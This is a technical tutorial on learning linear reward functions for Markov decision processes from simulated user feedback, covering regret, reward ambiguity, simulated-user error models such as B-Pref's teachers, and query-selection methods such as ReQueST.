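# Learning reward functions for Markov decision processes from simulated user feedback

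## What is being learned, and how the loop runs

Reinforcement learning and planning are two ways for a computer to choose a series of actions. Both need a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the computer can get into, and both look for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward function that captures what the user wants, so reward learning methods estimate it from data. The methods described here start with a guessed reward function, then run a loop that computes the best behaviour for it, shows a user recordings of that behaviour, and revises the guess using the user's feedback. During development, the user is usually a second program with its own reward function, which the learner cannot access.

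### The decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, suppose a robot must cross a field to reach a depot. The states are the cells of a grid over the field, and the actions are moves north, south, east and west. Transition probabilities give the chance of ending up in each cell after a move, and they depend only on the current cell and the chosen action. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used a grid where 30% of moves fail and send the agent in a random direction. A discount factor γ of, say, 0.9 makes reward worth 10% less for each step of delay. The last part of the MDP is the reward function R.

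A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. A trace is one recorded run of a policy, a sequence of states and actions (many papers call it a trajectory). The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average:

V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds. There can be several.

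Most of the methods assume a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of features of the state, such as whether the cell is muddy, and w holds one weight per feature. Features can be anything computable from the state, so the form is less restrictive than it looks, but a consideration that has no feature can never receive a weight. Because w is the same at every step, it comes out of the sum:

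V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. A policy's value depends on the policy only through this vector. Abbeel and Ng's grid had 16,384 cells but only 64 features, so 64 numbers were enough to calculate a policy's value under any weights.

Suppose the robot has two routes to the depot, where the run ends, and never slips, which simplifies the arithmetic. The direct route crosses two muddy cells and reaches the depot on the third step. The dry route crosses four plain cells and arrives on the fifth. The reward has two features, mud and depot. The user's hidden weights for them are −0.3 and 1, and the learner's first guess is −0.05 and 1.

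| Route | Mud in μ | Depot in μ | Value, hidden reward | Value, guessed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.71 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Dry | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Using the guessed reward, the robot goes through the mud. The regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the robot followed, both measured by the user's hidden reward w*. Here it is 0.59 − 0.22 = 0.37.

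regret(π) = max over π′ of w*·μ(π′) − w*·μ(π)

A learner in the field does not know w*. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) therefore uses a policy's maximum regret, which is its worst loss over all rewards still possible given what the user has said. If the mud weight could be anything from −0.3 to 0, the maximum regret is 0.37 for the direct route and 0.14 for the dry route. The paper's minimax regret criterion picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, so it picks the dry route of these two.

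### The loop

```
given: states, actions, transition probabilities, γ, features φ

1. choose initial weights w
2. compute an optimal policy π for the reward w·φ
3. run π and pick traces to show           [open: which traces]
4. collect the user's feedback on them     [open: user model]
5. update w from the feedback so far       [open: update rule]
6. unless the stopping limit holds,        [open: stopping limit]
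   go back to line 2
7. compute π for the final w and test it   [open: final test]
```

One pass through lines 2 to 5 is a round. The brackets mark five choices left to the developer, and published methods differ mostly in these choices. The feedback might be a score for a whole trace, a comparison of two traces, or a correction, meaning an improved version of a trace. The update might average, fit a regression or solve an optimisation problem, and the form of the feedback limits which of these can be used.

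Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, show the user one new trace per round and ask only whether it is better than the best so far. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) has the user set a slider between two paths and fixes the number of rounds, K, in advance. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, collect all their scores beforehand and repeat only the computation, stopping when the estimated values change by less than a threshold ε.

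Current systems also run this loop with large language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) covers systems in which a language model writes the reward as program code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on it, and the model rewrites the code based on the results. The paper rebuilds 14 published methods in one framework and runs six of them side by side. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns. The paper suggests this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. If so, these systems are largely solving the problem in the pseudocode above, which is to find w.

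### Why ask for judgements

Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why a user who can tell good behaviour from bad cannot just state the reward. The user has to turn likes and dislikes into exact numbers, which people find very hard. The numbers have to cover every state and action. People also easily confuse the reward for being in a state with the value of what the state leads to. For example, a dry ridge beside the depot looks like a good place for the robot to be, but it is good only because it is near the depot.

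Being good at a task does not help much in specifying a reward for it. Abbeel and Ng observed that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well, because it would have to trade off following distance, speed, lane changes and much else. Engineers instead tune the reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight published projects whose authors described how they chose their reward, and all eight had adjusted a linear reward until the resulting policy looked satisfactory.

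Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested how well people tune reward weights by hand. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated craft has to touch down between two flags. Participants saw pairs of clips, which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and the total reward their current weights gave to each clip. Five participants had only this information. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of test runs. The other six also saw an overall score for how well their weights agreed with the expert. They averaged 44 changes, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs. The groups were so small that the standard errors are close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the gain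 is uncertain. Still, the trained practitioners struggled to find weights that matched the expert's preferences, which the expert had expressed just by picking the better clip in each pair.

Demonstration is the other obvious way to convey a task, but people can't always provide one. A person may be unable to operate the machine. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives the example of simulated bodies with many joints and no human shape, for which asking for preferences is more natural. Akrour and colleagues considered swarms of robots, where the user has a goal for the swarm as a whole but cannot say what any single robot should do. El Asri and colleagues describe a telephone dialogue system that must choose a speech style. No human expert knows which style is best, so experts cannot demonstrate it, but they can still score the finished conversations.

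Methods that learn from demonstrations came first. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng presented a loop that alternates between guessing a reward and solving for its optimal policy until the policy's feature expectations match the expert's. In 2006, Freire da Silva and colleagues replaced the demonstrator with an evaluator who says which of two policies is better. Work on judged behaviour increased around 2011, when two papers at the same European machine learning conference brought preference learning into reinforcement learning. One of them, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, was motivated by robot swarms. *APRIL* and the dialogue scoring of El Asri and colleagues followed a year later. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human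 preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues applied comparisons of short clips to deep reinforcement learning, aiming to ask the human as few questions as possible.

### Why the first user is a program

A simulated user has a hidden reward function and uses it to compute answers to queries about traces. In the field example, the user would add up −0.3 for each muddy cell and 1 for the depot, with discounting, and then report the total or name the better of two traces.

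The main attraction of simulation is that the developer knows the true reward. With a human user, nobody knows w*, so regret can't be measured. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give this as their reason for simulating users in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons. Because the simulated answers come from a known reward, they can measure how much of that reward the trained agent earns. They can also control the errors. Their simulated user has separate settings for random mistakes, short-sightedness, skipped questions and ties, which they switch on one at a time to isolate the effect of each.

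Simulated feedback also makes experiments easier to repeat. Akrour and colleagues emulated their expert "for the sake of reproducibility" and averaged every result over 101 runs. Their method needed about 15 rankings per run to match IRL, so a human would have had to supply some 1,500 rankings for one curve on one task.

A good result with a simulated user is limited evidence that a method will work with real people. Earlier studies had mostly tested methods with perfect answers, but Lee and colleagues found that methods that did fairly well with correct answers often did poorly once some answers were wrong. The known reward can also be a poor stand-in for what people want. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural.

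### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even unlimited, error-free feedback rarely identifies a single reward function. Many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy.

- **The zero reward.** Set both weights to 0 and every route has value 0, so every route is optimal, including whichever one the user prefers.
- **Rescaling.** Weights of −0.6 and 2 double the value of both routes and leave their order alone.
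- **Potential-based shaping.** Pay the robot 0.9 for stepping onto the first muddy cell and charge it 1 for stepping off; after discounting, the two cancel and the direct route is worth exactly what it was.

The general form of the last case adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ, called a potential, is any function of the state that is zero wherever a run ends. Over a run, the additions cancel in sequence and leave only a term that depends on the starting state, which no policy can influence. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that rescaling and shaping always preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change to the reward can change the optimal policy in some MDP. Even adding a constant can do so. With the guessed weights the robot takes the direct route, but a bonus of 0.2 for every step before the depot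 makes the dry route better because it is longer.

In a particular MDP, the reward function can often vary much more than these rules suggest without changing the behaviour. Any mud weight below about −0.08 sends the robot along the dry route, so someone who sees only the behaviour cannot tell −0.1 from −5.

How much of this ambiguity remains depends on the feedback. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains ambiguous even with infinite data. Exact scores for complete traces determine the scale of the reward and leave open only a restricted kind of shaping and the reward of transitions that no run can reach. Error-free comparisons leave the scale open as well. Comparisons with errors can reveal more than error-free ones. If the user errs more often when two traces are closer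 in value, and the formula relating the error rate to the gap in value is known, the size of the gap can be calculated from the error rate.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants a good policy in the same MDP, since all the remaining candidate reward functions share their optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues identify error-free comparisons as an exception, because they reveal the order of a user's preferences but not their strength. For example, a user may rank a fast dry crossing above a slow dry one, and both above getting stuck, but this ranking doesn't determine whether a shortcut with a 30% chance of getting stuck is worth taking.

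The distance between learned and hidden weights is therefore a poor measure of success. A learner that returns −0.6 and 2 has the weights wrong by a factor of two but has zero regret. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the policy's performance, and they state that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

The ambiguity does cause trouble when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme case for rewards that depend on the state a move leads to. If the learner sees only an expert's policy, the learned reward can be anything wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones. The theorem doesn't cover rewards of the form w·φ(s), but they can have the same problem. Suppose a flood stretches the dry route from four cells to ten. Under the hidden reward, the dry route is still better, at 0.31 against 0.22 for the route through the mud. Learned mud weights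 of −5 and −0.1 produced identical behaviour on the old field, but now the robot stays dry with −5 and goes through the mud with −0.1.

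## Building the simulated user

A simulated user is a short program with three parts: a hidden reward that gives every trace a value, an answer format that determines which replies the user can give, and an error model that makes some replies wrong. If the code keeps these parts separate, the developer can change one without changing the others.

### The hidden reward

The simplest hidden reward is set by hand, like the weights of −0.3 for mud and 1 for the depot. The developer can check every answer on paper, which makes this the best choice for finding bugs. Success with this reward is poor evidence that a method works in general, since the method may happen to suit those two weights.

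Another option is the reward that comes with a benchmark. Lee and colleagues use the built-in rewards of four simulated robot tasks, including walking on four legs and pressing a button. Researchers can then compare results across papers. The developer can also train a second agent directly on the true reward and report the learner's return as a fraction of that agent's. However, each task has only one built-in reward, so it supplies only one simulated user.

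The developer can create any number of users by drawing their reward functions at random. With a linear reward, the program can draw each weight from a normal distribution and divide the weights by the length of the weight vector, so that every user's weights have the same scale. Some draws produce tasks that make no sense. For example, if the depot weight is negative, the robot does best by never arriving, so it helps to fix the sign of any weight when that sign is not in doubt.

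In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) draw whole reward functions instead of weights. They study assistive robots such as exoskeletons, where the reward depends on measured outcomes for the wearer. They sample reward functions for 30 simulated users from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, and rescale each to run from 0 to 1. With 30 users, they can test statistically whether one method beats another.

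Their learner also models the reward as a Gaussian process, which could make the task too easy, so they repeat the test with rougher functions, sums of polynomials and random neural networks. After 1,000 questions, the learner's average error on held-out pairs is between 6.4% and 7.7% for all four kinds of user. A linear learner's error levels off above 10% on the smooth nonlinear users. A developer who simulates only linear users would miss this failure.

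### Valuing a trace

In the field example, the value of a trace is its discounted total reward. Lee and colleagues instead use undiscounted totals over clips, which are fixed-length pieces of traces (50 steps for the walking tasks, 25 for the robot arm). Discounting affects the difference in value between two traces. Without it, the direct route is worth 0.4 and the dry route 1, so the difference grows from 0.37 to 0.6.

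Clips cause trouble when the reward arrives only at the end of a run. Suppose one clip shows the first two steps of the dry route, and another shows the robot stepping away from the start onto plain ground and back again. Both earn 0, so a user who adds up rewards rates them equal. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, explored a measure based on regret:

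gap = V(s₀) − (discounted reward in the clip + γᴴ V(s_H))

H is the number of steps in the clip, and V(s) is the value an expert policy would collect from state s. For the dry-route clip, the gap is 0.59 − 0.81 × 0.73 = 0. For the other clip, it is 0.59 − 0.81 × 0.59 = 0.11, so the user can now tell that the robot wasted time. Metz and colleagues also cite evidence that people judge behaviour relative to what they expected. In their simulated walking and running tasks, however, the gap closely tracked the discounted total, and they used the total in their main experiments.

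### The form of the answer

To produce scores from 1 to 10, Metz and colleagues collect a set of calibration clips and divide the range of their values into ten numbered bins of equal width. Suppose the calibration traces in the field have values from −0.6 to 0.6. Each bin is 0.12 wide, so the direct route gets a 7 and the dry route a 10. A dry route with one wasted step is worth 0.53 and also gets a 10, so the scores don't distinguish the two dry routes. Scores give some information about how much better one trace is than another, but they depend on the calibration range, which has to stay fixed or be recorded whenever it changes.

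Approval is a score with only two levels. With a threshold of 0.4, the user approves of the dry route and rejects the direct one. With a threshold of 0.1, the user approves of both, so the feedback doesn't show which route is better.

Comparisons don't need a calibration range, because the program only has to report which value is higher. Metz and colleagues discard pairs whose values differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation across clips. This removes the hardest questions, so the remaining answers are less noisy than a real user's would be.

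For a correction, the program has to produce a better trace. Metz and colleagues reset the simulator to the clip's starting state, run several well-trained policies from there, and keep the best result if it earns more than the original. If the simulator cannot restore a state, the program can ask an expert policy for a better action at a single step. The trained policies are not optimal, so the corrections may not fully agree with scores computed from the true reward. In a small MDP like the field, a planner can compute the optimal trace instead. A person might fix only the worst part of a trace, so a simulated user that supplies the optimal one may give more help than a real user would.

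The simulated user also needs a rule for when not to answer. In Lee and colleagues' design, it skips the question when both clips are poor, and the learner discards it. The program should still log the skipped question, because a real user would have spent time watching the clips.

### Errors in scores

The usual error model for scores adds Gaussian noise and rounds to a whole number:

score = round(s + e), with e drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

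If the correct score s is 7 and σ is 1, the user answers 7 in 38% of cases, 6 and 8 in 24% each, and 5 and 9 in 6% each.

Noise biases the scores at the ends of the scale. If the correct score is 10, half of the noise would push the answer past the top. If the program cuts these answers back to 10, the user gives a 10 in 69% of cases and the average score is 9.6. If it instead redraws the noise until the result fits the scale, the user gives a 10 in only 38% of cases and the average is 9.2. With either method, the best traces score too low on average, and asking the user again does not remove the bias.

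Metz and colleagues take the second approach, with σ equal to ten times a noise level. Their formula, read literally, limits the noise itself to between 1 and 10, which could only raise scores. An implementation should limit the noisy score instead. They also call the noise level β, but most papers on comparisons use β for the user's reliability, which is the opposite quantity.

### Errors in comparisons

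For comparisons, the standard model is the logistic choice rule, also known as the Bradley-Terry or Boltzmann model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B)))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliable the user is. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the error rate falls toward zero. The user chooses the dry route over the direct one in only 59% of cases at β = 1, compared with 90% at β = 6.

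The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. If the developer multiplies both hidden weights by ten, the gap grows tenfold and β = 1 gives 98% correct answers. Two papers that report β = 1 may therefore describe very different simulated users. The rule is attractive mainly because many learners assume the same formula when they update the reward. This also weakens the test, because the learner then has a correct model of the user's errors, which it would not have with a person.

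Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, use a "ridge" model, in which errors occur only when two traces differ by less than δ. With z = V_A − V_B:

P(A over B) = 0 if z < −δ; (δ + z) / 2δ if −δ ≤ z ≤ δ; 1 if z > δ

The user picks the dry route in 87% of cases when δ = 0.5 and in every case when δ = 0.3. The advantage is that δ is easy to calibrate, because it is in the same units as the value of a trace. A developer can set δ to the difference in value at which the user stops making mistakes.

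Akrour and colleagues also allow δ to vary over time, to cover a user who changes their mind or several people taking turns. If the program draws a new δ between 0 and 0.5 for each answer, the user picks the dry route in 98% of cases, because three quarters of the draws fall below the gap of 0.37.

### The B-Pref teachers

Lee and colleagues combine several kinds of error in one program. For clips A and B with total rewards V_A and V_B, it works as follows:

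```
1. if V_A and V_B are both below the skip threshold: no answer
2. if V_A and V_B differ by less than the tie threshold: answer "equal"
3. otherwise choose A or B by the logistic rule with parameter β
4. with probability ε, reverse the choice
```

They define six simulated users, which they call teachers. Each of the last five changes one setting of the first.

| Teacher | Changed setting | Behaviour |
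|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none (β → ∞) | Always picks the better clip |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs at random, more often on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | tie threshold above 0 | Calls close pairs equal |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |

In line 3, the Myopic teacher multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step clip by γ^(H−t). This γ is separate from the MDP's discount factor and shrinks early rewards instead of late ones. With γ = 0.9, a ten-step clip that earns 1 at the first step is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.39 to the teacher, while one that earns 0.5 at the last step is worth 0.5, so the teacher picks the clip with half the reward. In a 50-step clip, the first step has 0.6% of the last step's weight.

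Rewards have different scales in different tasks, so Lee and colleagues tie both thresholds to the agent's current performance:

threshold = 0.1 × (H / T) × R

T is the length of a full run and R is the current policy's average total reward. If clips have 50 steps, runs have 1,000 and R is 400, the threshold is 2. When R reaches 800, the threshold is 4, so a pair of clips whose rewards differ by 3 gets a definite answer early in training and a tie later. Reproducing the answers therefore requires a record of when the learner made each query.

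Two details can cause problems for a developer who copies these definitions. The Oracle has a skip threshold of 0, which is harmless when rewards are never negative. With the mud penalty, however, two traces that cross mud without reaching the depot both have negative totals, so the Oracle would skip the pair. Setting the threshold to minus infinity turns skipping off. The other detail is the Mistake teacher's error rate, which is 0.1 in the main text but 0 in the appendix. A rate of 0 would make this teacher identical to the Oracle. Later work that reuses the Mistake teacher, such as *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), sets the rate explicitly.

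### One pair under three models

Three of these models can be tuned to answer one question with the same probabilities. With β = 6 for the logistic rule, δ = 0.47 for the ridge model and ε = 0.1 for the Mistake teacher, each user prefers the dry route to the direct one in 90% of cases. The table also shows how often each user gives the right answer when comparing the dry route with the same route plus a wasted step, and with a run that stays on plain ground and never reaches the depot. All values include discounting.

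| Model | Dry or direct (gap 0.37) | Dry or one wasted step (gap 0.06) | Dry or never arriving (gap 0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 6 | 90% | 59% | 97% |
| Ridge, δ = 0.47 | 90% | 56% | 100% |
| Mistake, ε = 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The Mistake teacher is very good at detecting a single wasted step, but it gets even obvious questions wrong one time in ten. It suits a user who makes slips, such as pressing the wrong button. The logistic and ridge models suit a user who has trouble seeing small differences. A real user probably makes both kinds of error, and the program above can combine them. With β = 6 and ε = 0.1, the simulated user prefers the dry route to the direct one in 82% of cases.

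The choice also affects what a learner could infer in principle. The Mistake teacher errs equally often on every pair, so a learner cannot use its errors to infer the strength of a preference, as it could with errors under the logistic rule.

### Errors that depend on what the user sees

Two traces can look alike and still differ greatly in value, for instance if a ball ends up just inside or just outside a goal. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, model such cases by giving each pair its own probability of reversal, N:

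P(A over B) = p(1 − N) + (1 − p)N

Here p is the probability that the user would pick A without this extra error. If N is the same for all pairs and p is always 0 or 1, the result is the Mistake teacher. In one version, N is 1/d², capped at 1, where d is the distance between the two traces' lists of states and actions. At a distance of 2, the user reverses a quarter of the answers. At a distance of 1 or less, N is 1, so the user always picks the worse trace. A person who saw no difference would guess and be right half the time, so capping N at 0.5 is more realistic.

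Another version reverses the answers for the pairs whose two options get the most similar scores under the learner's current reward function. This is a demanding test for a learner but a strange model of a person, because it makes the person's mistakes depend on the learner's internal estimates.

### Separating execution, sensing and judgement

Some wrong feedback is not the user's fault. Park and Collins simulate three sources of noise separately and rescale all settings and outcomes to run from 0 to 1.

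1. Execution noise changes what the robot does. The program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each control setting before the robot acts.
2. Sensing noise changes what the learner records. The program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each measured outcome.
3. Judgement noise changes the user's answer. The program adds noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.02 to the reward of each option, and the user picks the option with the higher noisy reward.

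Judgement noise leads to a formula for the probability of a wrong answer. If the true rewards differ by Δ, then

P(wrong) = Φ(−Δ / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because both rewards are noisy. With σ = 0.02, the user is wrong in 24% of cases at a gap of 0.02, 7.9% at 0.04 and 0.23% at 0.08. At 0.16, errors practically never happen. The curve has nearly the same shape as the logistic rule, and σ, like δ in the ridge model, is in units of reward.

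In the field example, execution noise would be a wheel slipping into the mud, and sensing noise would be a map that marks a muddy cell as dry. Either can make a correct answer look wrong. If the robot slips and the user gives it a low score, a learner that uses only the planned route will match that score to a dry crossing. A developer who combines all errors into a single rate cannot tell whether to buy a better sensor or ask the user more questions. The program also has to specify whether the user judges the measured outcome or the true one, which is what a person wearing an exoskeleton feels.

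Park and Collins also let users adapt to the device. The effect of a given control setting drifts over time, completing 95% of its change by the 200th question, while the hidden reward stays the same. This separates a user whose body responds differently from one whose preferences have changed. They apply noise only during learning and compute the answers for the final test from the true reward, so the test measures the learner's errors, not the user's.

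### Language models as simulated users

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models as simulated users. Their methods differ mainly in whether they keep a known hidden reward.

The most direct way to build a simulated user is to describe the goal in words and let a model judge. Li and colleagues do this with Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that accept images as well as text. They first prompt the model to describe two images and say whether they differ with respect to the goal, such as keeping a pole upright on a cart. They then give the model this description and prompt it for a single number: 0 if the first image achieves the goal better, 1 if the second does, and −1 if the model is unsure or finds no difference. They discard the −1 answers.

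With this approach, the description of the goal replaces the hidden reward, and the developer has to measure the error rate rather than choose an error formula. Li and colleagues could measure it because both of their tasks also have a built-in reward.

| Task | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 45.8% wrong | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| Robot arm playing soccer | 46.3% wrong | 35.6% | 29.6% |

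The smallest model did little better than a coin toss, which would be wrong 50% of the time, so it barely worked as a simulated user. Many of the errors involved images that looked alike. In one soccer example, the model failed to notice that the ball was already in the goal. *TREND* (2025) also describes preference labels from such models as often unreliable. Qwen2.5-VL dates from early 2025, and newer models may well do better, so the error rate needs to be measured for each new model.

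A second approach keeps a numerical hidden reward but takes it from a language model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the simulated user judges pairs of written responses. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback assigns each response its hidden reward, and the program samples the user's answer by the logistic rule with β = 1. The developer can still look up the true reward of any response. The reward model is deliberately much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models that learn from it, since human preferences may likewise be more complex than anything the learner can represent.

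A third group of methods trains a language model to reply as real users do. *Mirroring Users* (2025) fine-tunes models on user feedback to predict people's choices in recommendation systems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a model for replies that a second language model cannot distinguish from the real user's, given that user's history. They argue against training the model to reproduce the one reply that the user happened to give. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) adds a hidden evaluation behind each user message, which includes a rating, whether the assistant followed the instruction, and whether the user reacts with praise, criticism or neither. A hand-written simulated user similarly separates the hidden reward from the answer, but here a model infers the rating from conversations.

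Users simulated by a language model can give written feedback, which is hard to produce with a formula. But the main reason for simulating a user is to be able to compute the regret, which is impossible if the reward behind the user's answers is unknown. A developer can keep both advantages by computing the answer from a known reward and using the language model only to put it into words.

For most projects, a hand-set reward with an error-free user is the sensible starting point, because any failure then points to a bug or a flaw in the method. The next step is to use randomly drawn rewards and a user who makes logistic or ridge errors. A language model is worth the extra cost mainly when the feedback is text or the learner has to work from images.

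### What to report

To repeat an experiment, other researchers need more than the name of the error model. They need:

- the hidden reward, its scale, and the random seed if the program drew it;
- the length of the clips, and whether the user discounts rewards;
- the answer form, including the calibration range for scores and any rule for discarding pairs;
- every error parameter, the order in which the program applies the rules, and any threshold that changes during training;
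- whether a repeated question gets a new random error or the same answer as before;
- whether the final test uses error-free answers;
- for a language model, the exact version, the full prompts, the images or text it receives, and the sampling settings.

If a simulated user's errors are independent each time it answers, a learner can ask the same question ten times and take the majority answer. But a person who misunderstood a clip the first time would probably give the same wrong answer again.

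A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, and sampling settings such as temperature and top-p control how much. *Mirroring Users* reports a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, and averages accuracy over five samples per situation. For hand-written users, Metz and colleagues generate five feedback datasets of 10,000 clips for each environment, which shows how much the results depend on which clips the user sees. Park and Collins had to tune some of their alternative users, and did so with different random seeds from the 30 in the final evaluation. If the same seeds were used for both, a developer could adjust the users, even unintentionally, until the preferred method won.

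## Computing the policy and choosing which traces to show

In each round, the program first computes a policy for the current weights. In a small MDP like the field, a planner can do this exactly and quickly. The program then chooses which traces the user will judge, which limits what it can learn about the reward from the feedback.

### Value iteration and policy iteration

Value iteration keeps an estimate V(s) of the discounted reward that the robot can still collect from each state. It sweeps over all the states, applying the update

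V(s) ← R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

until the values almost stop changing. In each state, the policy then takes the action with the highest expected next value. Every sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ.

Policy iteration starts from a complete policy. It finds the policy's exact value in every state by solving a set of linear equations, then changes the policy to choose the action with the highest expected next value in each state. It repeats both steps until no change improves the policy. No pass makes the policy worse, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the procedure ends at an optimal one.

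With a linear reward, the same equations can produce feature expectations instead of values:

μ(s) = φ(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) μ(s′)

The program can store each policy's feature expectations μ(π) and later compute an old policy's value under new weights w with one dot product, w·μ(π). The stored policy with the highest value under the new weights is a good starting point for the next run of policy iteration.

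Value iteration can likewise start from the previous round's values. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, values lie between −10 and 10. Values initialized to zero could then be off by as much as 10, and it takes up to 66 sweeps to bring the error below 0.01. If the update changed no state's reward by more than 0.01, the old values are off by at most 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, and 22 sweeps are enough.

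### Approximate policies and unknown transitions

In large problems, the planner finds only an approximately optimal policy. If its value estimates are wrong by up to e, the resulting policy can fall short of the optimal value by up to 2γe / (1 − γ), which is 18e at γ = 0.9. The user's judgement of a trace is still valid, because it concerns the trace, not the policy that produced it. But poor behaviour no longer proves that the learned reward is wrong. With a simulated user, the developer can run the planner on the hidden reward, and if that policy is also poor, the planner is causing the problem.

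If the transition probabilities are unknown, the program can estimate them by counting how often each action led to each state. With images or continuous states, it needs a learned model. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) train neural networks on recorded exploration to predict transitions. Their agent uses model predictive control: it plans a sequence of actions with the learned model, carries out the first one, and plans again.

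Learning the transition model can take more human time than learning the reward. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) applied this approach to a simulated 3D arena where an agent collects apples. People spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the transition model and 10 hours giving feedback on the reward.

### What the best policy's traces hide

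The simplest choice is to show traces from the current best policy. They require no extra work and show the user what the robot would do. They are also good at exposing rewards that are too high, because the policy steers the robot toward overvalued states and the user sees the result.

Rewards that are too low are harder to detect, because the policy avoids the undervalued states. Suppose the user doesn't mind mud, so the hidden mud weight is 0, but the learned weight is −0.3. The robot always takes the dry route, so no trace contains mud. The user scores this route at 0.59, exactly as the learned reward predicts. The direct route would be worth 0.73, so the robot has a regret of 0.14, but more of these traces would not reveal it, and the loop can stay on the wrong route.

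Random traces don't depend on the learned reward, so they avoid this problem, but they may never show the user important states that are far away or take a precise series of actions to reach. A robot choosing among four moves at random takes the direct three-move route once in 64 runs, but it takes any particular 20-move route only about once in a trillion runs.

### ReQueST: asking about hypothetical behaviour

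Reddy and colleagues designed a method, ReQueST, that constructs traces instead of recording them. It searches for a trace τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the trace would be, p is its probability under the learned transition model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. ReQueST builds a separate trace for each of four versions of J:

- the disagreement among several reward networks, measured as the average divergence of each network's predictions from the group's mean prediction;
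- the total predicted reward, to find states that the networks overvalue;
- the negative of that total, to find unsafe states;
- the distance from traces that the user has already labelled.

One of their experiments uses a square map with a goal and a trap. A simulated user labels each move as good, unsafe or neutral. Training runs all start in the lower left corner, far from the trap, but in the final test the agent starts in the upper right corner, close to it. The researchers compared ReQueST with two baselines that could only show runs from the training start. One followed the best policy for the current learned reward, and the other moved at random. Neither baseline learned about the trap. Their agents never completed the test, and 75% of their runs ended in the trap. ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

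The researchers chose starting points to make the baselines perform poorly. When the test began in the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. On this map, setting λ = 0 also let ReQueST query a single jump from the start to any point, which no real run could contain. When the researchers let a baseline query random points too, ReQueST's remaining advantage was that it learned faster. Much of its success therefore came from being able to query places that the training runs didn't reach. The results average only three random seeds.

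Impossible traces are less useful when the user has to interpret images. In a car racing game, ReQueST worked best when its traces strictly followed the transition model. The most useful criterion for choosing traces also varied by task. Removing the disagreement traces hurt performance on the map, while removing the low-reward traces hurt performance most in the racing game, where they supplied examples of driving off the road.

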